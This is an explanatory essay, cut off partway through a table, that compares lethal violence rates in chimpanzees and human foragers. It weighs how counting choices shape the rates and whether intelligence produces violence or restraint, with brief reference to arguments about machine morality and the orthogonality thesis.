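# Does intelligence make violence worse? Killing rates in humans and chimpanzees, and the argument that intelligence creates restraint

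## The question, the two rival claims and the terms needed

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. Chimpanzees sometimes kill other chimpanzees, and people kill other people in murders, feuds, raids and wars. "Lethal violence" means any killing of one member of a species by another, including infanticide. People are far more intelligent than chimpanzees, so comparing the two species looks like a natural experiment on how intelligence affects violence. If people kill more, intelligence might make violence worse, and if they kill less, it might create restraint. Writers have drawn both conclusions, sometimes from much the same facts.

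In the mid-1970s, the chimpanzees Jane Goodall was studying at Gombe, in Tanzania, split into two factions, and animals that had grown up together began killing each other. Goodall had thought chimpanzees were like people but nicer. Afterwards she decided that they had a brutal side "just like we do", according to KIOS's *What a chimpanzee 'civil war' can teach us* (2026). In 2026, a team led by the anthropologist Aaron Sandel described a second such split, at Ngogo in Uganda. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* reports that one half made 24 attacks on adult males and infants of the other half between 2018 and 2024.

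Chimpanzees have no language, ethnicity or ideology, so Sandel suggests that if they can fall into this kind of conflict, the cultural differences people usually blame for human wars may matter less than everyday relationships. Dunn (2026) reports in *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* that John Mitani, who has studied the same chimpanzees since 1995, interprets the killings differently from the many people who liken them to human conflict.

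The disagreement extends beyond Ngogo. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles writes that humans are thousands of times less violent than other primates, but doesn't say by what measure. He thinks the most likely reason is the complex human brain. The primatologist Richard Wrangham, interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Why are humans so kind, yet so cruel?*, says humans are extreme in killing and in aggression between groups, and equally extreme in how docile they are within their groups.

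### How chimpanzees live

A chimpanzee community is a lasting group that shares a territory. It contains several adult males and several adult females, and the males stay for life in the community where they were born. The members are rarely all together. During the day they split into parties that vary in size, duration and membership, which researchers call fission–fusion. The Ngogo community was exceptionally large, with nearly 200 members at its peak; Miles puts the usual limit at about a hundred.

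Neighbouring territories overlap at the edges. Most contact between communities consists of calling from a distance, according to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, but some meetings end in chases and attacks, and a few in deaths. Chimpanzees also form patrols, which gather and travel quietly to the border. Because the neighbours are scattered in parties, a patrol may find one or two of them alone, and many attackers can kill a lone victim at little risk to themselves.

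### The two claims as arguments

The case that intelligence makes violence worse runs as follows.

1. Killing members of one's own species sometimes brings the killer a gain, such as land, food or safety.
2. Intelligence adds means of killing (weapons, coordinated attacks), plans that lower the killer's risk, and motives that a simpler mind could not have, such as fear of an enemy who has not yet done anything.
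3. A creature with more means, better plans and more motives will kill more often, unless something holds it back.
4. So, other things being equal, more intelligent creatures kill more.

The case for restraint starts from the costs.

1. Violence usually costs the attacker something in the long run: injury, retaliation, or the loss of a partner who was worth more alive.
2. Intelligence lets a creature foresee those costs and set up arrangements, such as agreements and police forces, that make cooperation safe.
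3. A creature that foresees the costs and can cooperate safely will usually hold back.
4. So, other things being equal, more intelligent creatures kill less.

Many who hold the second view also argue that understanding others leads to caring about them, a claim that needs separate evidence.

The opening premises of the two arguments are compatible, since killing can benefit the killer in one situation and harm it in another. There is decent evidence that killing sometimes benefits chimpanzees. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* reports that after the Ngogo community had killed many of its neighbours and expanded its territory, its females had more births and more of their infants survived. Roscoe, an anthropologist who studied warfare in New Guinea, defends the second premise of the first argument. According to a University of Maine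 account, he argues that humans have an aversion to killing, and that their highly developed intelligence explains how they manage to kill efficiently despite it.

The third premise is the weak point in both arguments. Each assumes that killing depends on what the killer stands to gain and lose, and intelligence plausibly changes both. A better planner can see how to ambush a neighbour and can also foresee the revenge that would follow. Reasoning alone does not settle which effect is larger. Intelligence may make killing rarer but each outbreak worse, in which case both sides could find evidence for their claims.

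### "Intelligence Is Good"

The restraint view has a slogan, "Intelligence Is Good", which J. Storrs Hall put over a passage in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*. In that passage he argued that smarter creatures behave better, because he wanted to show that machines more intelligent than people could also be more moral. A reader repeated the slogan in a comment under Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, an online exchange between the head of an AI safety institute and an AI developer. The reader turned it into a general rule that smarter creatures tend to be kinder, and listed four supports for it. Each support needs a different kind of evidence, and the meaning of "intelligence" changes from one to the next.

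| Support | What could test it | What "intelligence" means here |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Proofs and simulations showing when cooperation beats cheating, then fieldwork on whether those conditions hold | Foreseeing consequences and recognising partners |
| Comparisons between animals | Killing rates in many species, with other differences between the species taken into account | The typical mental ability of a species |
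| Comparisons among modern humans | Studies of individuals' test scores and later violence, with upbringing and income taken into account | A person's score on a test |
| Moral progress over history | Long records of killing and other harms | Accumulated knowledge and institutions |

Hall makes three of the four points in his chapter. He says that criminality falls as IQ rises, that honesty benefits people in the long run and smarter people are more likely to see this, and that people have become better over forty thousand years mostly by becoming smarter. The comparison between animals is largely the commenter's addition. Hall comes closest to it when he repeats someone else's remark that vervet monkeys lack empathy.

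Hall's historical argument fits awkwardly with a comparison of species. He holds that human genes have hardly changed over those forty thousand years and that ideas have improved instead. If so, the "smartness" that made people more peaceful grew through culture while brains stayed much the same, and comparing human and chimpanzee brains does not capture that growth.

The game theory Hall relies on shows that cooperation can win, but Hall's slogan also requires that intelligence make creatures better at finding cooperation or keeping it going. The evidence comes from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs met repeatedly and could cooperate or cheat each time. An extremely simple program called tit-for-tat did well by cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move. A commenter under *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* argues that cooperative systems dominate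 the living world because game theory favours them, but that would apply to ants as much as to people. Hall also admits that the pressure to return favours may disappear where some agents are far more able than others.

### Intelligence, cruelty, restraint and benevolence

Intelligence in this comparison means the ability to learn, reason, plan and reach goals in many settings, whatever those goals are. Ben Goertzel, the AI developer in the 2012 exchange, uses a similar definition, under which a system that achieved the goal of rearranging every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would count as intelligent. He is uneasy about this and would like a definition under which some goals are stupid in themselves. The neutral definition is the right one for testing Hall's slogan, because if being intelligent included having good goals, the slogan would be true by definition and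 no count of killings could test it.

Cruelty is causing suffering willingly or with indifference, whether or not the victim dies. Restraint is not harming others when able to, for whatever reason. Benevolence is caring about the good of others for its own sake, which requires more than restraint.

A low killing rate may be evidence of restraint, but it is not evidence of kindness. According to *Chimpanzees make tactical use of high elevation in territorial contexts*, chimpanzees can judge the number of their rivals from the calls they hear, and they do not approach when the calls suggest that the other side is larger. A patrol that turns back for this reason spares its neighbours, but not out of kindness. Immanuel Kant made a similar point about humans in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he wrote that even a race of devils could build a state if they were intelligent enough. They would keep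 the peace because each could see that it was in his own interest.

Miles thinks that Kant's devils cannot fully explain human behavior. The devils would need almost perfect long-term reasoning, which evolution does not produce, and they would still be devils, whereas he considers humans a genial species. He may be right, but we could not tell from the killing rate. We would need other evidence, such as people helping strangers who can never repay them.

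A count of killings also leaves out cruelty that does not kill. A slave owner, for example, may keep people alive for decades because they are worth money to him.

### Reactive and proactive aggression

Reactive aggression is an impulsive attack in response to a threat or frustration, while proactive aggression is a planned attack made to achieve a goal. The Christian Science Monitor gives the example of a cat, which may lash out reactively if someone pats its belly without warning, but is being proactive when it creeps up and pounces on a foot.

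In *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, Wrangham (2018) uses this distinction to explain how a species can be both gentle and murderous. He argues that humans have a high propensity for proactive aggression, like chimpanzees and unlike bonobos, but a low propensity for reactive aggression, which makes them more like bonobos than chimpanzees in that respect. This partly reconciles his view with Miles's, because people are remarkably peaceful if we count fights and blows in daily life, but not if we count ambushes, executions and battles.

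The distinction matters for the rival claims because the same mental capacity may reduce one kind of aggression and increase the other. *Honor in the Wild*, drawing on Wrangham, links the evolution of self-control to both changes, since it let people hold back an angry blow and also wait, plan and strike together. If that is correct, the question of whether intelligence raises or lowers "violence" may have no single answer.

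The line between the two kinds is not sharp. A man who ambushes someone days after being insulted by him shows features of both. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that both kinds can occur in the same person and that researchers dispute whether a strict division works.

### Two ways to measure killing

The violent death rate is the number of deaths from lethal violence per 100,000 individuals per year. The share of deaths from violence is the percentage of all deaths that are killings. Writers on this subject use both, and a reader who confuses them can go badly wrong. To convert one into the other, one needs the overall death rate:

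violent death rate = deaths from all causes per 100,000 per year × share of deaths from violence

Suppose that 3,000 of every 100,000 people die each year and that 2% of the deaths are killings. The violent death rate is then 3,000 × 0.02 = 60 per 100,000 people per year. In a healthier population, where only 800 of every 100,000 die each year, the same 2% share gives a rate of 16. The share can also change while the rate stays constant. If an epidemic doubles the deaths in the first population to 6,000 and the killings remain at 60, the share falls from 2% to 1%.

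The homicide rate that governments publish is narrower than the violent death rate. It counts unlawful intentional killings per 100,000 people per year and normally leaves out deaths in war.

No chimpanzee community has close to 100,000 members, so researchers calculate killing rates per 100,000 by scaling up from small numbers. If they watch a community of 150 for 20 years, they have 3,000 individual-years of observation. Three killings in that time make a rate of 100 per 100,000 per year, and a fourth would raise it to 133. Scientific American's *Quitting the hominid fight club* objects to such rates because they are scaled up from small numbers, and contrasts one such estimate, 2,790, with the 18 killings that researchers had witnessed.

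### What a fair test needs

The first step is to count the killings in each species. Chimpanzee records combine observed killings, which someone saw, with killings inferred from a body or wounds and killings suspected because a healthy animal disappeared. Human records also have gaps.

To be comparable, the human and chimpanzee counts have to use the same measure and include infants and war deaths for both species or for neither. The choice of populations also matters. Jill Pruetz, who studies chimpanzees in Senegal, told The Christian Science Monitor that West African chimpanzees are typically less violent than the East African ones Wrangham observed. Among humans, a subsistence society, meaning a small society that forages or farms for its own use largely outside state control, may give a very different figure from a modern state.

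If a difference remains, the next step is to rule out causes other than intelligence. Unlike chimpanzees, people have laws, for example, and a long history of selection against hot tempers may also have changed human behaviour. Where chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers have similar rates of killing between groups, there is also more than one possible explanation. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* points out that both may have inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor, or each may have evolved it separately.

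Two species provide only one comparison, so it also helps to compare humans with each other and see whether more intelligent people do less harm than otherwise similar people who are less intelligent. Any answer must also consider cruelty that leaves its victims alive, which neither measure includes.

Hall generalises to intelligent minds of every kind when he gives AIs a very good chance of being more moral than people. That is reasonable only if there is a firm pattern among apes and humans, and even such a pattern would guarantee nothing about other minds if the orthogonality thesis is true. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

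## How killings among wild chimpanzees are counted

Jane Goodall began watching the chimpanzees of Gombe in 1960, and no one there recorded a killing until 1971. This gap is weaker evidence of peacefulness than it seems, because researchers spent most of the 1960s either getting the animals used to people or watching them at a small feeding area near the centre of their territory, where they came for bananas (Wrangham 2010, *Chimpanzee violence is a serious topic*). Observers began following them across the whole range only around 1968. In 1971 David Bygott, the first to go regularly to the borders, saw an attack that killed an infant from another community.

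The Gombe community split into a larger group, Kasekela, and a smaller one, Kahama, which averaged ten members. Between 1974 and 1977, the Kasekela males attacked their former companions one at a time. Researchers saw the fatal attacks on four Kahama males and one female, and they found the body of a fifth male. Two more males vanished. Counting only the witnessed attacks gives five killings. Including the body gives six, and including the disappearances gives eight.

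In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) classify killings as observed, inferred or suspected. Suspected killings include disappearances of healthy animals and deaths from wounds that other chimpanzees may have caused. Disappearances of adolescent females are not counted, because females normally leave to join another community at that age and a missing one is probably still alive.

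Most attacks happen where nobody is watching. At Ngogo, according to *Learning to Fuse Temporal Proximity Networks* (2025), an observer follows one adult male for an hour and records which chimpanzees are within 100 metres of him. The rest of the community is elsewhere in the forest. The number of observed killings is therefore a minimum, and adding suspected killings may make the count too high, because healthy chimpanzees also die of accidents and sudden illness.

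### The survey of 2006

Wrangham and two colleagues made an early attempt to turn such records into rates. Their 2006 survey covered nine communities in the five longest-studied populations that had more than one community: Gombe and Mahale in Tanzania, Budongo and Kibale in Uganda, and Taï in Ivory Coast. They left out the years before observers knew a community well, which reduced 185 years of study to 158.

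Wrangham and his colleagues found that including suspected cases raises the median rate of killings between communities from 69 to 287 deaths per 100,000 per year. The median for killings within communities rises only from 271 to 287. Disappearances affect the rate between communities much more because observers often find no body when a male dies on the border.

Wrangham doesn't say whether these medians include infants. The within-community figure almost certainly does, because the survey lists no suspected killings of adults or adolescents within a community, so only suspected infanticides could have raised it. The two medians also can't be added to get a total, because the median community for one kind of killing need not be the median for the other. The communities that lost many members to their neighbours were not the ones with many internal killings.

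### A pooled rate, worked by hand

A reader can calculate a killing rate from the survey's appendices. Multiplying each community's average size by its years of usable data gives its chimpanzee-years.

| Community | Site | Average size | Years of data | Chimpanzee-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonso | Budongo | 50.0 | 10 | 500 |
| Kahama | Gombe | 10.0 | 5 | 50 |
| Kasekela | Gombe | 46.3 | 39 | 1,806 |
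| Mitumba | Gombe | 22.0 | 9 | 198 |
| Kanyawara | Kibale | 44.1 | 14 | 617 |
| Ngogo | Kibale | 144.0 | 8 | 1,152 |
| K-group | Mahale | 25.7 | 16 | 411 |
| M-group | Mahale | 79.0 | 35 | 2,765 |
| Northern | Taï | 61.2 | 23 | 1,408 |
| Total | | | 159 | 8,907 |

The years add up to 159 instead of 158 because of an error in the M-group row, where 37 years of study minus three poorly known years should leave 34. Correcting it lowers the total to about 8,830 chimpanzee-years and changes the rates below by about 1%.

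The summary tables list 21 observed or inferred killings of adults and adolescents, 16 between communities and five within them. Dividing 21 by 8,907 and multiplying by 100,000 gives 236. Including suspected cases, infants or both gives the other three figures.

| Killings counted | Adults and adolescents only | Infants included |
|---|---|---|
| Observed and inferred | 21 killings, 236 per 100,000 | 52 killings, 584 per 100,000 |
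| Suspected cases added | 37 killings, 415 per 100,000 | 75 killings, 842 per 100,000 |

All four figures come from the same fieldwork, but the highest is more than three and a half times the lowest. The 236 is the number of grown chimpanzees killed for every 100,000 chimpanzees of all ages. If we also leave infants and juveniles out of the denominator, about 5,600 chimpanzee-years remain, and the rate becomes 374.

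A more serious fault in the pooling is that eight of the 21 victims belonged to neighbouring communities that nobody was studying. Their deaths are in the numerator, but the years they and their companions lived are not in the denominator, so the rate is too high. Counting only the 13 victims from the nine studied communities lowers it to 146 per 100,000 per year. Six of those 13 came from Kahama, which contributes just 50 of the 8,907 chimpanzee-years. Kahama's rate is 12,000, and the rate for the other eight communities is 79.

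None of these figures is the true rate. Observers also miss some killings, which lowers every figure by an unknown amount. The example is still useful for judging claims about chimpanzee violence, because any single rate depends on decisions about how to count infants, disappearances and neighbours.

Infant killings are probably the largest gap in the counts. The 2006 survey lists one infanticide within the Budongo community, from 1967. *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* covers 24 years there and reports 11 definite cases, four almost certain and nine suspected. Counting all 24, the average is one a year. Even in a community of a hundred, that would be an annual rate of 1,000 per 100,000.

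### The survey of 2014

Wilson and colleagues doubled the number of chimpanzee communities covered to 18, with a combined 426 years of observation. They found 152 killings, of which 58 were observed, 41 inferred and 53 suspected. Fifteen of the 18 communities had at least one. Most of their analysis used only the 99 observed and inferred killings. Four bonobo communities, observed over 92 years, had a single suspected killing, though *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* has since described another death.

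Males made up 92% of the attackers. Females sometimes joined in, but when they acted without males they killed only young infants. About 63% of the victims came from a different community than their attackers, even though communities seldom meet. At Kanyawara, observers recorded encounters with neighbours on only 1.9% of the days they followed chimpanzees, while members of the same community could attack each other on any day.

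In the 30 killings between communities where the researchers knew the numbers on both sides, the attackers outnumbered the defenders by a median of 8 to 1. Wrangham had predicted such odds with his imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which holds that chimpanzees attack to kill when the two sides are hostile, normally because they belong to different communities, and the attackers outnumber the other side by enough to run little risk. A patrol that meets a lone male neighbour has such an advantage in numbers, and killing him leaves the other community with one fewer male for later contests over land.

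Wrangham considers several rival explanations and finds little support for them. Chimpanzees don't attack strangers regardless of the odds. The attacks are probably not the work of a few unusually violent males either, because all seven adult males tested responded about equally strongly when researchers played recordings of a stranger's call. No one had shown that attacks depend on whether food or fertile females are at stake that day.

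#### Comparing the explanations

The 2014 survey was designed mainly to test this kind of explanation, in which killing is an adaptive strategy that evolved because killers on average leave more offspring. The survey compared it with the explanation that people cause the killing by feeding chimpanzees, cutting down their forest, hunting them or bringing in disease. If killing is a by-product of such interference, it should be most common where interference is greatest.

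The researchers measured human impact by whether people had regularly fed the community, the size of the protected area, and a disturbance score. The score was the sum of five ratings, each from 1 to 4, for habitat damage, harassment, hunting, loss of predators, and how used to people the animals were when the study began. To test the adaptive view, the researchers used the number of males aged 12 or over, the number of chimpanzees per square kilometre, and whether the community belonged to the eastern or western population.

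They then fitted 16 statistical models, each with a different combination of these measures, to the number of killings each community had committed. The best one used only males and density:

expected killings per year = exp(−3.6 + 0.081 × males + 0.21 × density)

By this formula, a community with 10 males and two chimpanzees per square kilometre would commit about one killing every eleven years. With 20 males, it would commit about one every five years.

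Adding variables to a model never worsens its fit to the data, so the researchers ranked the models with a score that rewards fit and penalises extra variables. They used the scores to give each model a weight, which is roughly the probability that it is the best of the 16. The model with males and density had a weight of 0.40 and the model with all three human-impact measures had 0.059, so the evidence favoured the first by 6.8 to 1. That ratio alone is not overwhelming, but two of the three human-impact measures also had the opposite effect from the one expected, because fed communities and more disturbed communities killed less in that model.

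The evidence for the adaptive view is weaker than the evidence against human impact as the explanation. When the researchers left out Ngogo, which had unusually many males and killings, the effect of the number of males was no longer clearly different from zero. When they added suspected killings, the effect of population density became uncertain instead. The formula also predicts killings per community, not per animal. It predicts slightly more than twice as many killings in a community with 20 males as in one with 10, which is close to what would happen if each male were equally dangerous in both.

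The formula also underestimates killings in a community outside the original data. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* reports that a community at Loango in Gabon, with seven or eight adult males and about one chimpanzee per square kilometre, killed neighbours at a rate of 0.8 a year. The formula would predict one killing in about sixteen years.

### The human-impact dispute

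The critics have three main objections, and they stand up to the evidence unequally well.

The oldest objection concerns the bananas fed to the chimpanzees at Gombe. Goodall herself worried about the feeding. Scientific American quotes her as saying that after it began, the males fought far more than before and the chimpanzees moved about in large groups more often. The writer Margaret Power later argued that the feeding had created something like an artificial food crisis, which may have led to the killings of the 1970s. Wrangham replies that the heaviest feeding was in 1966–68, while the killings came six or more years later and several valleys away. The feeding could still have had a slow effect, but Wrangham has stronger evidence from Ngogo, which Power had suggested as a more informative site because it was undisturbed. Nobody has ever fed the Ngogo chimpanzees, and once researchers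 could follow them, they found a higher killing rate than at Gombe.

The second objection is that the 2014 survey measured human disturbance badly. In The New York Times article *Lethal Violence in Chimps Occurs Naturally, Study Suggests* (2014), the anthropologist Robert Sussman said the researchers had not established a lack of human interference. Brian Ferguson, an anthropologist who studies war, gave an example in Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive*. Logging at Budongo first improved the chimpanzees' food supply, because the trees that grew back were more productive, but later logging seems to have harmed it. A four-point scale of habitat damage counts both as the same kind of disturbance.

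Wilson and most of his co-authors replied in a post that the science journalist Horgan published as *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*. They titled their reply with the claim that human impacts are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to explain the violence. The survey includes an example of each point. Ngogo, a relatively undisturbed site, had the highest killing rate, and Bossou in Guinea, the site people had changed most, had no killings.

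Ngogo is good evidence, but Bossou isn't because, as Wrangham had already pointed out, its chimpanzees live isolated from others and so have no neighbours to kill. Ferguson is also right that a crude scale makes a real effect harder to detect. So the survey gives good reason to reject the claim that chimpanzees kill only because of people, but leaves open whether particular kinds of disturbance make killing more common in particular places. The primatologist Frans de Waal, who took no part in the research, went further, telling Mongabay that supporters of the human-impact view "have lost the argument" (*Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees*, 2014).

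#### Too few killings?

Horgan and Sussman also objected that the killings are too rare to support a theory. Horgan counted 31 cases from 1960 to 2010 in which researchers directly saw chimpanzees kill a member of another group. Seventeen of the victims were infants. Over a combined 215 years of observation at nine sites, that is about one killing per site every seven years.

Wrangham agrees that the killings are rare, but chimpanzee communities are small, so even rare killings can mean a high risk for each member. One killing every seven years in a community of 50 is one death in 350 chimpanzee-years, or 286 per 100,000 per year. Horgan's figure and Wrangham's rates can therefore both be right. But the rates are imprecise because there are few cases, and a few bad years in one place can dominate them.

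Ferguson developed this last point into a criticism of the adaptive view, in a reply that Horgan published as *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are “Adaptive”*. He rejects the idea that chimpanzees evolved a tendency to kill outsiders whenever the risk to themselves is low. He accepts that they kill and, in *Born to Live*, that they have sometimes made war, which he defines as organised and potentially lethal violence against another group. He also accepts that they may fight when food is short, though he thinks people usually cause the shortage.

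He argues that if killing serves to weaken rival communities, we should count the males the rivals lose and subtract the males a community kills among its own members. He took the observed and inferred killings from the 2014 survey and separated out nine exceptional years, four at Gombe and five at Ngogo. Those years were 2% of the observation time but contained 15 of the 32 killings of weaned males. In the other 417 years, chimpanzees killed nine weaned males from other communities and eight from their own, a net gain of one. Adding the infants known to be male changed this to a net loss of three. Putting the nine exceptional years back gave a net gain of nine males in 426 years, or one every 47 years.

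This undercuts the picture of chimpanzees steadily wearing down their neighbours, but it is less damaging to the hypothesis itself. Observers follow their own study community, so they are much more likely to learn of a death there than in a neighbouring community, and the subtraction doesn't correct for this. Ferguson also notes that the sex of most infants from other communities was unknown, so his count leaves them out. And natural selection can favour a behaviour that usually gains nothing if it occasionally gains a great deal. In that case, the nine years he sets aside would be the ones that mattered most.

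There is now some evidence of how much a community can gain by killing its neighbours. Between 1998 and 2008 the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 neighbours, 13 of them in one area to the northeast. In 2009 they moved into that area and enlarged their territory by 22%. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* compares the three years before the expansion with the three years after. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's risk of dying before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. A better fruit supply could also have caused these changes, but the proportion of trees in fruit had not risen.

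This is a single expansion by an exceptionally large community, with no second community for comparison. It shows that chimpanzees who kill their neighbours can have more offspring as a result, as the adaptive view requires. It doesn't show that chimpanzees have evolved to kill whenever the risk to themselves is low, which is the narrower claim Ferguson disputes. He has since set out his full case in *Chimpanzees, War, and History*, a book Horgan (2025) praises in *Anthropologist Demolishes Claim That War Is in Our Genes*. The two sides disagree less than such headlines suggest, since both now accept that the killings happen and that competition over resources is part of the reason.

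### The Ngogo split

The community that had gained this land then split in two. In June 2015 a party from its western cluster heard companions from the central cluster nearby and ran away instead of joining them. The two clusters avoided each other for six weeks, which nobody had seen before. By 2018 they were separate groups with separate territories. UT Austin puts the Western group at 83 chimpanzees and the Central group at 107.

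*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the next seven years the Western group killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants of the Central group. The researchers observed 20 of these killings and inferred the other four, according to the summary in Sciency Thoughts' *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026), which is more detailed than the news reports that say they witnessed all 24. The total excludes another 14 adolescent and adult males of the Central group that disappeared without having looked ill. The killing has continued since the study's data ended, and Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* puts the toll at 28.

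The old doubt about bananas doesn't apply to Ngogo, but people may still have contributed to the split there. In early 2017 a respiratory epidemic killed 25 of the chimpanzees, including one of the last males who still moved between the two sides. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) describes the epidemic as caused by humans. It may have helped complete the split, but it can't have started it, because the two sides began avoiding each other in 2015 and the first patrol against former companions took place in 2016. Sandel's team also suspects that the community's large size, competition for food and mates, a change of alpha male, and the deaths of several well-connected adults in 2014 contributed.

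As the imbalance-of-power hypothesis predicts, several Western chimpanzees on patrol attacked a member of the Central group each time. But the Western group was smaller, with 10 males over the age of 12 to the Central group's 30, which complicates the hypothesis. The Western chimpanzees needed to outnumber their opponents only at the place of the attack, and they could evidently do so more often because they were more close-knit than the Central group. Arizona State University's *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* reports that the Western group has since pushed the Central group out of much of the land they used to share.

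The 2014 formula also fits this case poorly. For a community with 10 males, it gives about one killing every six years, even at Ngogo's old density of 4.5 chimpanzees per square kilometre, but the Western group committed 24 in seven years. The hypothesis also assumes hostility between groups, so it can't explain why animals that had groomed and patrolled together became enemies.

#### What the rate of 3,376 means

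Mongabay reports that the Central chimpanzees died in these attacks at a rate of about 3,376 per 100,000 per year, compared with a median of about 100 in other chimpanzee populations. The denominator is the Central group alone. At that rate, 24 deaths imply 711 chimpanzee-years, or an average of about 102 animals over seven years, which matches a group that began with 107 and was losing members.

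Other choices are defensible and give very different results. If we divide by all 190 chimpanzees in the two groups, the rate is about 1,800. If we keep dividing by the Central group but count only the seven mature males killed, it is about 985. If we instead add the 14 males who disappeared to the original 24 victims, it is about 5,300.

Comparing the split with a median of 100 makes it look even more extreme than it was, because the comparison is between the victims' side of one outbreak during its worst years and typical communities over long periods. Kahama is a closer match. Its rate was even higher, at 12,000, but that figure is based on only six deaths in a tiny group.

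To estimate how much such outbreaks add to a chimpanzee's long-run risk of being killed, we need to average them over the peaceful years too. Genetic evidence suggests that communities split about once every 500 years. If a community of 190 had 24 such killings every 500 years, they would add only about 25 deaths per 100,000 chimpanzees per year to its long-run rate. This estimate assumes that every split is as deadly as Ngogo's, and researchers have observed only two splits.

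## How killings among people are counted

Researchers have watched chimpanzees kill, but anthropologists rarely see a murder, so estimates of how often people kill rely on what witnesses tell fieldworkers, damaged bones, old court records and, for recent decades, official statistics. Each source misses different killings, and for most of the human past, bones are the only source.

### Richard Lee's count among the !Kung

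The !Kung, or Ju/'hoansi, lived by hunting and gathering in the northern Kalahari Desert when the anthropologist Richard Lee arrived in 1963. In *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, Lee (2018) recalls that he and his colleagues documented about 25 homicides over a 50-year period, which he found hard to reconcile with the title of a popular book that called the !Kung harmless. Many of the victims had died before Lee arrived, so the count depends on what people remembered and were willing to tell him.

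The rates that other writers quote start from a slightly smaller count, 22 killings in 35 years. Our World in Data's *Data review* (2013) lists 42 violent deaths per 100,000 per year before the state established its authority over the !Kung, and 29 afterwards. A population of 1,500 reproduces both numbers, provided that the second covers 50 years:

22 killings ÷ (1,500 people × 35 years) × 100,000 = 41.9

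22 killings ÷ (1,500 people × 50 years) × 100,000 = 29.3

So the rate of 29 is probably the average for the whole half-century, and the rate under state rule must have been far lower. With Lee's later total of 25 killings, the 50-year average is 33.

Using a different population figure would change the rate much more. Works in Progress' *The prehistoric psychopath* puts the research population at 350 to 450. Dividing the 22 killings by 400 people instead of 1,500 gives 157 per 100,000, nearly four times the usual figure. The smaller number probably covers only the people Lee's team studied closely, while the killings came from a wider area. If so, 157 is too high for the same reason the pooled chimpanzee rate is.

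With so few deaths, a couple of people can also change the rate a lot. In their 2022 report *How violent was the pre-agricultural world?* (also published as *Violence Before Agriculture*), Thomson and Halstead link 11 of the 22 killings, directly or indirectly, to two dangerous men, whom other !Kung eventually killed. Without those 11 deaths, the rate would fall from 42 to 21.

Lee's count leaves out infants. The demographer Nancy Howell found an infanticide rate of 1.2% among the !Kung. If that means 1.2% of births, and there are about 3,000 births per 100,000 people a year, roughly matching deaths, infanticide would add 36 to Lee's rate and nearly double it. Thomson and Halstead believe that none of the forager rates they use includes infanticide.

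Whether 42 is a high rate depends on the comparison. Gat (2015) notes that it is more than four times the 1990 homicide rate of the United States. Lee compares the !Kung with Baltimore and Detroit, where the homicide rates were 36.8 and 40.1 in 1972. He adds that the !Kung fought no wars in the twentieth century, whereas violence killed Europeans at close to 100 per 100,000 per year between 1914 and 1945. Gat's comparison is fairer for homicide alone, since Lee chose two unusually violent cities. Lee is right that war has to count in a comparison of all lethal violence, although he chose the worst three decades.

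### Pinker's figures

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker used counts like Lee's and evidence from skeletons to argue that people in societies without a state died by violence far more often than people in modern states do. On average, 15% of the skeletons from his 21 archaeological sites showed signs of violent death. He put the share of deaths from war at 14% among recent foragers and 24.5% among tribal peoples, including those who mixed hunting with gardening. At a typical forager death rate of about 3,000 per 100,000 people per year, 14% is about 420 war deaths per 100,000 people per year.

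Most of the criticism concerns which societies Pinker included. Lee examined a chart of 27 non-state societies in Pinker's book. He found that 12 were from New Guinea and nearby, most of them farming societies, and five were Californian or Plains Indians. At most five resembled the small, mobile, egalitarian bands in which Lee thinks people lived for most of their history. In an earlier talk, Pinker had presented seven societies as "hunting and gathering", although six of them farmed.

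The forager figures also include the Aché of Paraguay, but all 46 Aché war deaths in the source were people shot by Paraguayans. Those deaths were part of the violence on a colonial frontier and are weak evidence of how often foragers killed each other.

Our World in Data traced Pinker's numbers back to their sources and corrected a few. It found no reason to think he had cherry-picked them, because he had used everything his sources contained. Those sources, however, mixed farmers with foragers. Stateless farmers belong in the sample for Pinker's own question, which is whether people kill less under a state. But readers are wrong to take the 15% as the rate for most of human existence, when nobody farmed.

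### Eight forager societies

Halstead and Thomson, an independent researcher with a master's degree in anthropology, wanted a figure for that earlier period. They started with the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's list of recent foragers whose way of life could plausibly have existed between 45,000 and 15,000 years ago.

Boehm began with 339 foraging peoples. He removed mounted hunters such as the Comanche, because prehistoric foragers did not ride horses. He also removed fur trappers who depended on trading posts, groups that exchanged meat for their neighbours' grain, and settled peoples with hierarchies, such as the Kwakiutl of the Pacific coast. That left just over 150 societies. He chose 49 of these, looking for a wide geographical spread, full descriptions, and fieldwork done soon after contact with outsiders. Thomson and Halstead found usable killing rates for only eight of the 49.

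| Society | Violent deaths per 100,000 per year | Share of deaths from violence | A problem with the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania | 6.6 | 3.2% | The rate leaves out killings by other peoples |
| Andaman Islanders | 20 | 0.7% | The British had begun to punish killers |
| !Kung, Kalahari | 42 | 1.3% | Half the deaths involve two men |
| Canadian Inuit | 100 | 3.3% | Thomson and Halstead could not trace the original source |
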